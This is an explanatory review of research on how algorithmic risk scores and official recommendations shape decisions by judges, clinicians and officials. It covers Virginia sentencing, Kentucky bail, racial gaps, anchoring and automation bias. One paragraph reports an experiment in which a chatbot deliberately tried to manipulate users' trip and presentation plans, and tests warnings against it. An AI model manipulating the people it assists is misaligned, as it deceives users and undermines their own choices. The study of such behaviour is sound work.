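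| Sentencing rule | All eligible defendants | Under-23s relative to older defendants | Black defendants relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | +1 (not significant) | +4 | No significant change |
| No custody for any low scorer | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| No custody for low scorers facing jail, 12 months in jail for those facing prison | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| The same, with average sentences for high scorers | +5 | +11 | −2 |
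| No custody for any low scorer, average sentences for high scorers | −7 | +16 | +1 |

Under every rule, strict adherence would have disadvantaged young defendants much more than judges' actual decisions did. The published article also lists less incarceration as a benefit of strict adherence, but that result depends on the rule, and incarceration rises under one of them. The rules that give high scorers an average sentence are harsher, probably because averaging replaces the occasional diversion with a short time in custody. None of the simulated racial differences is statistically significant.

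### Race in Virginia

Virginia's risk tool for nonviolent offenses did not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence, mainly because of differences in prior incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed the racial gap in sentences statewide, though their working paper's estimates cannot rule out a relative increase of 12 per cent in Black defendants' sentences.

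In the appendix, Black defendants received sentences about 12 per cent longer than other defendants with the same score and guideline sentence before the same judge. The difference is about 15 per cent without holding the judge constant, so most of it arises within individual judges' caseloads. The difference also barely changes when the researchers add their own risk prediction, which includes race. Since the statewide racial gap did not grow when the tool was introduced, judges and prosecutors were probably already treating Black defendants more harshly, and continued to do so when they had the score.

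In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac also looked separately at the judges whose decisions jumped most at the cut-off. In these judges' courts, the tool's arrival raised Black defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their relative sentence length by about 17 per cent. This happened partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores. The result is concerning but exploratory. Stevenson and Doleac decline to generalise from it because a judge can show a large jump by chance, and judges who respond strongly to a tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

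### Differences between judges in Kentucky

Kentucky judges gave lenient bail to white and Black defendants at nearly the same rate until 2011, when the legislature recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90 per cent of cases. Judges then became more lenient, especially toward white defendants. Albright, in the March 2024 version of the Kentucky study, estimates that the recommendation raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among Black defendants.

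If judges had followed the recommendations strictly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. In practice, according to Albright's presentation of the results, the gap was 9.3 points, with 46 per cent of white defendants and 36.7 per cent of Black defendants avoiding it.

One possible explanation is that individual judges trusted lenient advice less when the defendant was Black. The Intercept (2020) described a 2019 study of Kentucky in roughly this way, quoting Stevenson as saying that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones.

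Albright's later analysis gives this explanation little support. When the statistical model allows each judge to respond to the advice differently, the racial difference in the advice's effect shrinks from 8 points to about 2 and is no longer statistically significant. About three-quarters of the difference therefore comes from differences between judges. By the central estimate, at most the remaining quarter comes from the same judge deviating more often for Black defendants, and it could also be chance. Only 16 per cent of cases involved Black defendants, so a modest racial difference in how individual judges respond would be hard to detect.

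A racial gap can arise even if every judge ignores race, because the judges who follow lenient recommendations less often may see more Black defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, all recommended for lenient bail. One follows 90 per cent of the recommendations and sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, while the other follows 60 per cent and sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Together they give lenient bail to 84 of the 100 white defendants (72 + 12) and 66 of the 100 Black defendants (18 + 48).

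Kentucky's geography makes this pattern likely. Judges there work in particular counties. In more than half of the counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30 per cent are. When a judge's share of Black defendants was 10 points higher, the judge's response to the advice was about 4 points smaller. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect lenient advice to protect them less from public criticism. Judges' race, sex, experience, elections and past misconduct rates do not explain the pattern. But after accounting for whether a county is rural, the link with defendants' race is no longer statistically significant, so something else about urban courts may be responsible. The April 2025 version of Albright's paper no longer includes race among its results.

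### Experiments with judges and officials

Experiments with fictional cases can test how judges would treat the same defendant with a different background, which court records cannot show. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a written case and varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the assessment may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. Alternatively, judges may see poverty as a reason for sympathy until a risk assessment makes them think of it as a cause of reoffending.

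The Virginia data complicate this finding. Unemployed defendants there received sentences about 7 per cent shorter than employed defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence. Unemployment is only a rough measure of poverty, and the comparison does not show how judges would have treated the same people without the tool. Still, it suggests that judges in real courtrooms can remain sympathetic to poorer defendants when they have a risk score.

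In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They define selective adherence as following advice more readily because it matches a stereotype. The first study, with 605 participants, tested only whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and found no evidence that they did. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, but the effect was no stronger for an algorithm's advice than for a human expert's.

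The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to timing. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because they used a discriminatory algorithm, and officials may have been unusually alert to bias. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Civil servants may also behave differently from the earlier participants. Repeating the study with officials in a country without a recent scandal would help to separate these explanations.

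### Bias, mercy or a different aim

Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants looks most like a case of judges having a different aim from the recommendation. American criminal justice has long treated young people as less culpable, and every state has a separate system for minors. Stevenson and Doleac therefore doubt that judges who divert young defendants are simply misjudging their risk. If they are right, the judge made the decision herself. She could accept that a defendant was likely to reoffend but give that less weight than the sentencing commission did, and the public can fairly ask her to defend that choice.

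Judges might still show mercy to young white defendants but not to young Black defendants with the same scores and charges. To check, researchers would need to analyse age and race together and know judges' reasons, which Virginia requires judges to record only in some cases. Judges must justify a sentence outside the guidelines in writing, so they have to explain sparing a high scorer. They don't have to explain jailing a low scorer against the tool's advice, because the guidelines allow both diversion and the ordinary jail term for low scorers.

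A judge might also be harsher with one group because she has private information about risk. Researchers can test this by comparing the defendants she only just decides to release. If she applies the same standard to everyone and predicts accurately, the Black and white defendants in this borderline group should reoffend at about the same rate. If the Black defendants reoffend less, she is releasing them only at a lower risk than white defendants, either from hostility or because she overestimates their risk. Comparing everyone she releases would not work, because one group may contain more people who are obviously safe.

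Equal scores may not mean equal risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, note that a tool may discriminate if it recommends release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who are equally likely to misbehave. If a tool overstates one group's risk, a judge who is more lenient towards that group corrects the error, while a judge who defers equally to every score passes it on. The tool's designers then share responsibility for the resulting gap. Such an error is hard to establish without knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

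If a judge treats defendants of different races differently for no good reason, she is responsible for the disparity, whatever the tool recommended. But most of Kentucky's gap came from differences between judges. When that happens, a review of each judge's record could clear all of them and leave the statewide gap unexplained. The legislature issued uniform advice and let each judge decide how far to follow it, so it shares responsibility for the gap.

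Judges can also cite a score to support a decision they would have made anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges at pretrial hearings selectively cited scores to justify punitive decisions, which helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If a judge had already decided to set bail, her agreement with the tool does not show that it influenced her. A court could detect such cases by asking judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score.

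## Does seeing a score change how people weigh the evidence?

Court records can show that judges decide differently once they have a score, but not why. Some of the change may be sensible, since a judge who learns that an accurate tool rates a defendant as high risk ought to become more worried. Other effects are harder to defend. The judge may anchor on the score, search less for other evidence, or start giving risk more weight relative to the other factors in the case. To separate these effects from ordinary learning, it helps to know how much a sensible judge would revise their estimate of the risk after seeing the score.

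### How far should a reader move towards a score?

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court or committing a crime, and then sees that a tool puts it at 40 per cent. If her estimates and the tool's are typically wrong by the same amount, and their errors are independent, her best estimate is halfway between them, at 30 per cent. If their typical errors differ, the share of the distance she should move is

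(her error)² / [(her error)² + (tool's error)²]

Suppose a decision maker estimates a probability at 20 per cent and a tool estimates it at 40 per cent. If she is typically wrong by 10 points and the tool by 5, she should move 100/(100 + 25), or 80 per cent, of the way towards the tool's estimate, to 36 per cent. If the tool is typically wrong by 20 points, she should move only 20 per cent of the way, to 24 per cent.

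Researchers use the "weight of advice" to measure how far people move towards advice they receive. It is the final estimate minus the first, divided by the advice minus the first, so 0 means that the person ignored the advice and 1 that they adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.5 as the usual benchmark for rational use of independent advice, and cites research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way on average. But 0.5 is right only if the person and the adviser are equally accurate. The benchmark also assumes that their errors are independent, and a judge and a tool that rely on the same criminal record will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the judge should ignore a tool whose typical error is twice the judge's own, and adopt the number from a tool whose typical error is half the judge's.

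A weight of advice is hard to interpret unless researchers know how accurate the person and the algorithm each are. Researchers can learn more by changing something that should make no difference. Anchoring is the likely explanation if a meaningless number still moves people, or if they reach different answers when they see the same evidence in a different order. To detect reduced search, researchers can record what people look at and whether they miss errors that the file would have revealed. It is reasonable for people to check a reliable tool less often, but worrying if they don't check more when its advice looks odd. To detect whether people give risk more or less weight, researchers can compare decisions about defendants whom people consider equally risky. New information should change a judge's estimate of the risk, but not how many needless jailings she would accept to prevent one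 failure.

### Anchoring on the number

The clearest evidence of anchoring in law comes from an experiment with dice rather than an algorithm. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave five months on average, compared with eight months for those who rolled a high number. The roll was irrelevant to the case and should not have affected the sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several other experiments in which judges anchored on numbers.

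Experiments with risk scores are harder to interpret. In one pair of experiments, lay people recruited online rated real defendants using scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in many American state courts. Seeing the true scores did not make their predictions more accurate. They were right 54 per cent of the time without the scores and 51 per cent with them, while COMPAS alone was right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers then lowered every score by up to three points for one group and raised it by up to three for another. On a ten-point scale, the first group's ratings averaged 3.9 and the second group's 6.0. The scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points, so the ratings moved at least a third as far as the scores.

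That is a large influence, but it doesn't prove that anyone was irrational. The participants couldn't have known that the researchers had altered the scores, and a person who believes a score is genuine should adjust their estimate towards it. The experiment shows that a wrong score would affect people's judgements of risk much as a correct one would.

Rosbach and colleagues found a similar influence among professionals. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI's figure had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first answer, and more when time was short. Overall accuracy improved, but in about 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. The measured influence may be too large, because the experts re-examined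 each image the second time. If this brought them closer to the truth, it would usually have brought them closer to the AI's figure too.

### Searching less for other evidence

People may accept advice because checking it takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* showed 2,784 people tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked them to verify figures that an AI had extracted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong figure when doing so took extra work. This was not rational updating, because the extra work didn't make the figure any more likely to be right. But saving the effort may have been sensible for people with little at stake.

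Radiologists have more reason to check, but wrong advice can mislead them badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These differences overstate the harm of wrong suggestions compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions probably improved accuracy. The results also don't show whether radiologists anchored on the suggestion or looked less carefully at the image.

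In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward chose drug doses for patients with sepsis, saw an AI's recommendation and then chose again. A third of the recommendations were dangerously high or low. The 19 doctors whose gaze the researchers could track looked at dangerous recommendations 37 per cent more often than safe ones, but they did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more often.

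The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the algorithm's dangerous recommendations. In most cases they didn't need to go back to the chart to spot the error, because they had just examined the patient and the errors were extreme. A subtler error might have been visible only to someone who checked the chart again.

### Giving risk more weight

A score draws attention to risk, and may lead people to give it more weight relative to a defendant's liberty or a family's need for a loan. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested this online with 2,140 lay people. Some decided whether to jail defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Half of the participants saw a tool's risk estimate, without a recommendation.

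Green and Chen had a separate group estimate each person's risk, with or without the tool, so that they could compare decisions about people whose perceived risk was the same. Without those estimates, they could not have told whether the tool changed how people weighed risk or only how risky they thought each case was. The experiment with 340 judges, in which a risk assessment hurt poor defendants and helped affluent ones, has this problem.

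In the bail cases, the tool made participants respond more strongly to risk. It lowered the chance of jail by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 per cent and raised it by 8.7 points at a perceived risk of 60 per cent. In simulations based on these responses, this stronger response to risk widened the gap between Black and white defendants' jailing rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

In the loan experiment, the tool cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, yet participants rejected slightly more applications with it (23.1 per cent) than without it (22.1 per cent). At a perceived risk of 30 per cent, the chance of rejection was 8.7 per cent without the tool and 18.8 per cent with it. Green and Chen calculate that rejections would have fallen to about 15 per cent if the tool had changed only people's estimates of risk. Participants seemed not to notice any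 change in how they weighed risk. Those who had seen the tool expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk.

Green and Chen interpret this as a change in how people balance risk against other aims, which in a real agency would amount to a change of policy that nobody had voted for. But the tool may instead have changed how people use the percentage scale. The people who estimated risk were not the people who made decisions, and someone who sees "20%" on the screen may type a lower number without feeling that the loan is any safer. Decisions would then have stayed the same because people's view of the applicants had not changed. Researchers could test this by asking people to rank applicants by risk instead of giving percentages. Green and Chen say that their data rule out a related explanation, that the tool merely made people more confident.

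### Judging before seeing the advice

If seeing advice early distorts people's judgement, an obvious remedy is to have them decide first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates along with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the estimates and could then revise it.

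The screen showed a red triangle whenever the AI's confidence in a finding reached 60 per cent. A finding at 61 per cent is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59, but radiologists who saw the AI's estimates from the start were 24 percentage points more likely to report findings just above the threshold than just below it. For radiologists who made their own judgement before seeing the estimates, the gap was 11 points. The triangle probably caused little of that gap, because they changed their minds in the AI's favour on only about 4 per cent of flagged findings. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the full 24 points. The effect came mostly from findings that were not life-threatening.

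Judging before seeing the AI's estimates barely affected accuracy, which was 90 per cent, against 91 per cent for those who saw the estimates at once and 94 per cent for the AI alone. On findings where experts usually agree, those who judged first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and slightly worse when it was right (94 against 96), because they agreed with it less often in both cases. A person's own first answer can also be an anchor. Those who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

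Results for lay people are similarly modest. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) found only a marginal gain in accuracy when people predicted before seeing the score. They also report that *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), which asked online workers to predict reoffending, detected no anchoring and no difference in performance.

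The most favourable result for judging before seeing the advice comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). The study gave 160 trainee teachers in China 12 classroom problems with written AI recommendations, half of them misleading. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged first. When the advice was sound, their odds were 0.82 times as high, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.13.

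Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice first are right 50 per cent of the time when it is misleading and 80 per cent of the time when it is sound. Yan's odds would mean that judging a case before seeing the advice raises accuracy to about 66 per cent when the advice is misleading and lowers it to about 77 per cent when it is sound. The gain is nearly 16 points and the loss just over 3, so judging first improves overall accuracy only if more than about 18 per cent of the advice is misleading. Half the advice in Yan's experiment was misleading. A tool that is wrong in one case out of 20 might do more good if people saw its advice from the start, though Yan's results are also consistent with judging first causing no loss of accuracy when the advice is sound.

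### Prompts, explanations and warnings

Explaining an AI's reasoning may not help people spot its errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) note in *To Trust or to Think* that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance and may increase it. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulation looked at the AI's explanations no more often when its advice was dangerous than when it was safe.

Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept an answer. The screen might hold back the advice until they ask for it, or make them wait. Among 199 participants, three such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. They helped most among people who already enjoy effortful thinking, so the agency reviewers who most need help might benefit least. Fogliato and colleagues add that such designs have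 taken people more time.

Requiring more effort from people does not always make a warning more effective. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. People with no protection followed the chatbot's steering 71.7 per cent of the time, and a warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 per cent. When the same warning also required a written reply, it had no detectable benefit over no protection. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also measured responses only to manipulative suggestions, so the warning might have put people off good advice too.

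The wording of a warning can affect how people use advice, even when the information is the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe experiments set in a medical context. They told some participants how often an AI was right and others how often it was wrong. Participants who were told how often it was wrong followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions. An AI that is wrong 20 per cent of the time is right 80 per cent of the time, so both descriptions justify the same weight, and at least one group was not weighing the advice rationally.

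Designers can also have a model flag risks without recommending what to do. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline and send either medical help or the police. Without AI, neither group treated Black or Muslim men differently. When a biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so became about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Clinicians were not significantly less affected than the other participants. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the bias disappeared from both groups' decisions.

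The flag probably worked for the non-clinicians because they ignored it and so agreed with the model less. Flags from an unbiased model did not significantly change their decisions either. Clinicians did better, following the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's, perhaps because the biased model raised so many. But the estimates for the two models overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

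One option is to withhold advice when the AI's prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of hospital staff, found that this reduced the harm from bad advice but led clinicians to miss more real cases (false negatives).

### Accountability and planted cases

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested this on two groups of people using automated aids and reported a benefit among those who felt accountable. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Automation bias in these experiments meant making errors, either by missing real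 problems or by following false instructions.

Merely reminding people of their responsibility may achieve less. In a more recent experiment with an AI-supported dashboard, people checked more when given information about the system's errors, but not when given information about their own responsibility. What people must justify probably matters too. If a court asks for reasons only when a judge departs from the advice, the judge can easily avoid writing them by following it.

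Agencies could also plant cases with known errors among the real ones, as Festor and colleagues did in their simulation. They did not test whether planted cases make reviewers more careful, but such cases do measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, which an override rate cannot. Assessing an individual reviewer takes many planted cases. If she catches 16 of 20 errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to over 90 per cent. The errors must also be realistic, because a reviewer who notices a tenfold overdose may still miss a small one.

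### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Many experiments on automation bias use online workers who have no stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts doing tasks like their own work. When such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point had about 60 per cent lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

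The mammogram and crisis-hotline experiments show that expertise does not remove the problem. Green and Chen also argue that judges and financial professionals share many of lay people's biases, and that lay people using risk tools in earlier experiments behaved much as judges do in practice. But laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect, because researchers often make a large share of the advice wrong and fictional files contain little of the private information that professionals use to resist a bad score.

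The best test with real cases found almost no effect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a randomised experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants. The researchers built two equally good models, which gave different scores to 73 per cent of the applicants, and randomly selected which model's score the officers saw. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

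The officers' independence is less striking than it looks. Most disagreements were of one or two points, so the experiment changed the advice only slightly. The score also predicted the university's decision from its past decisions, and officers reading essays and recommendation letters had little reason to defer to it. The margin of error allows an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter because only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in.

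Bail judges have less time and less material. Releases dropped at the mid-Atlantic city's threshold, which shows that a tool can sway these judges. It does not show whether they anchored on the score, searched less for other evidence, or sensibly learned from the score.

### Why people both over-trust and under-trust algorithms

One habit can produce both automation bias and algorithm aversion, even though they sound like opposites. Suppose a judge always moves her estimate halfway towards a tool's score. If the tool's errors are half the size of hers, she should move 80 per cent of the way, so she looks averse to algorithms. If its errors are twice the size of hers, she should move only 20 per cent of the way, so she looks too trusting. Her attitude to algorithms is the same in both cases, and her mistake is failing to adjust for each tool's accuracy.

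Within an hour, the intensive-care doctors let through 17 per cent of the AI's dangerous recommendations and stopped 29 per cent of its safe ones, although some of those refusals may have been reasonable disagreements about the dose. Whether the advice was safe did not significantly affect how far they moved their own doses towards the AI's.

Telling reviewers to trust a tool more will tend to make them reject fewer correct scores but accept more wrong ones, and telling them to trust it less will tend to do the opposite. To reduce both kinds of error, reviewers need to recognise when the tool is wrong. Some can do this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow scores that the system had miscalculated.

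## Does a recommendation work by making mistakes less costly to the decision maker?

If following official advice protects a judge from blame, a recommendation could change her decision without changing her estimate of the risk. Kentucky judges already had risk scores when the legislature added recommendations in 2011, so researchers can try to test this idea there by separating the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction.

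### Kentucky adds advice to an existing score

One agency handles pretrial services in all 120 of Kentucky's counties. Within 24 hours of a booking, one of its officers telephones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants cannot pay a bondsman to put up money they lack. McKay cites Keith White, whom police arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, and because White could not pay, he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

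In 2011 the officers scored each defendant with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and the lack of a verified local address added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the risk level.

The law took effect on 8 June 2011 and recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

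The law recommended lenient bail (Albright's term for release without a money condition) in about nine in ten cases, but judges had previously released only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that to keep that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4. It set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

### Isolating the effect of the recommendation

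Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, while the checklist stayed the same. (Her main regression table lists 142,466.) The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she dropped those offences to keep the mix of defendants constant.

Her first method, differences-in-differences, compares how bail decisions changed over time for two groups of defendants. Those at low or moderate risk began to receive a recommendation in June 2011 and those at high risk did not, so any extra change in the first group is evidence of the recommendation's effect. Lenient bail rose by about 16 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, from a base of 31 per cent, an increase of roughly 50 per cent. The rate for high-risk defendants hardly changed.

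The second method uses only defendants near the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points received the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their records were almost equally bad. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to give lenient bail just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation did not cause all of that gap. The label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was already 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points (the published figures are rounded). Since 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, this is a relative increase of about 40 per cent near the cut-off.

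One remaining problem is that the officer could choose whether to mention the risk level until the new law made it compulsory in June 2011. In some cases, then, both the score and the advice were new to the judge, and Albright had to estimate how many.

She used the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Lenient bail fell by 7.9 points at that border before the law and by 9.9 points after it. If judges who heard the labels reacted to them equally in both periods, judges must have used the labels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). So the 6.2 points can include at most a fifth of the moderate-to-high label's effect. That effect was at most 8.1 points, because four-fifths of it has to fit within the old gap of 6.5. A fifth of 8.1 is 1.6, and subtracting that from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation alone therefore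 raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent, for defendants near the cut-off.

The estimate falls from 50 to 30–40 per cent mostly because the lower figures cover only people near the cut-off, for whom the uncorrected estimate was already 40 per cent. The 50 per cent figure covers everyone at low or moderate risk.

The lower bound is also less certain than it looks. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points is not statistically significant, and the data from before the law cover less than three months. The law may also have made the distinction between "low" and "moderate" matter less to judges, since both labels now carried the same advice. In that case, 80 per cent is too high. If the true share was 60 per cent, the same calculation would give a lower bound of 1.9 points instead of 4.6.

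A separate test makes it unlikely that the labels explain the whole effect. Albright looked at people charged only with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about 7 per cent of the cases. Any judge could tell without a label that these defendants were low risk. Two-thirds of them already received lenient bail before the law, and that share rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards, so the advice evidently changed decisions in these cases too.

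### A judge who counts the cost to herself

Albright explains the result with a small model of what each choice costs the judge. If the judge sets money bail, the defendant may fail to pay and stay in jail, and the judge bears some cost for detaining him. If she gives lenient bail, the defendant may miss court or commit a crime, and she bears the cost of a mistake that everyone can see. Misconduct by someone who paid money bail costs her nothing in the model, because it makes her caution look justified. She therefore sets money bail when

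chance of misconduct > (chance of detention × cost of detaining) ÷ cost of a visible mistake

Suppose half of the defendants given money bail cannot pay it, and a judge loses 1 unit when she detains someone and 5 when she makes a visible mistake. She sets money bail when a defendant's chance of misconduct is above 0.5 × 1 ÷ 5, or 10 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent chance gets money bail, because her expected loss is 0.75 if she releases him and 0.5 if she sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends lenient bail and takes part of the blame for a bad release. If that halves her loss from a mistake to 2.5, the cut-off rises to 20 per cent. Her expected loss from releasing the same defendant falls to about 0.38, so she releases him, even though she still thinks he has a 15 per cent chance of misconduct.

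Albright compares this theory with one in which recommendations matter only as information. If the second theory were right, bail decisions should not have changed, because judges could already learn the risk level from which the recommendation was calculated. Decisions did change, and she concludes that the evidence is consistent with recommendations making mistakes less costly to judges.

The court records show that the law led judges to set more lenient bail, and that most of the effect near the cut-off probably came from the recommendation. The claim that a recommendation reduces blame is an inference, because Albright has no data on what newspapers or voters said about judges whose released defendants offended, or on what the judges expected them to say. In her interview with McKay, she said only that some of the blame "may go to the legislature".

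Her wording has become more cautious. The March 2024 version of the paper attributed the change to "reputational cover" and reported a 50 per cent effect for marginal cases. The November 2024 abstract kept the phrase but lowered the reported effect to 40 per cent. In April 2025 the abstract referred to judges' reduced "liability" and gave a range of 30 to 40 per cent. The latest abstract keeps that range but attributes it only to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", and adds that algorithms can work through preferences as well as predictions. Albright (2025) lists the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in a CV updated that December.

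The broader wording is easier to defend, because a cost need not involve blame. If the cost of a mistake stays at 5 in the example above, but having to give a reason for money bail costs the judge 0.5 units of effort or embarrassment, money bail costs her 1 unit in total. The cut-off becomes 1 ÷ 5, which is again 20 per cent. Bail records would therefore look the same whether mistakes became less costly or money bail became more costly.

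### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

The effort of giving a reason was small, but it is hard to rule out as an explanation. A judge who makes many such decisions may not think it worth explaining herself in a case she could decide either way. The requirement to give a reason took effect together with the recommendation, so Albright's methods measure only their combined effect. Blame alone does not easily explain judges' decisions about misdemeanour defendants with clean records. These defendants seldom do anything that could embarrass a judge, so protection from embarrassment should be worth little in their cases, whereas giving a reason takes the same few words for any defendant. But a judge who sets money bail for such a defendant may be the kind who worries about the rare case that goes wrong, and she would value the protection.

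The law also made lenient bail the default, and people tend to stay with defaults even when leaving them has no downside. But in a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that Kentucky's median judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The median judge thus overrode the advice in nearly two-thirds of these cases, compared with 11 or 12 per cent for release recommendations in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city. The default could still have influenced judges who had no strong view.

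Deference to the legislature would have similar effects. A judge may think that elected lawmakers are entitled to decide how much risk the state should tolerate, and follow their advice out of duty. One of Albright's examples fits this explanation at least as well as hers. After New York changed its bail laws, judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. They may have been protecting themselves or just describing their legal position. The example is also limited because a law that forces a release goes further than a recommendation.

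The recommendation could also have worked by giving judges information. Kentucky's judges heard "moderate", not a probability, and Albright's model assumes that the levels told them only how defendants ranked. Suppose a judge with a cut-off of 10 per cent believed that moderate-risk defendants misbehave 15 per cent of the time. When the legislature recommends releasing all of them, she might reasonably conclude that the true figure is lower, perhaps 8 per cent, and start releasing them even though the consequences of a mistake for her haven't changed. This explanation works less well for misdemeanour defendants with clean records, whom judges already knew to be safe.

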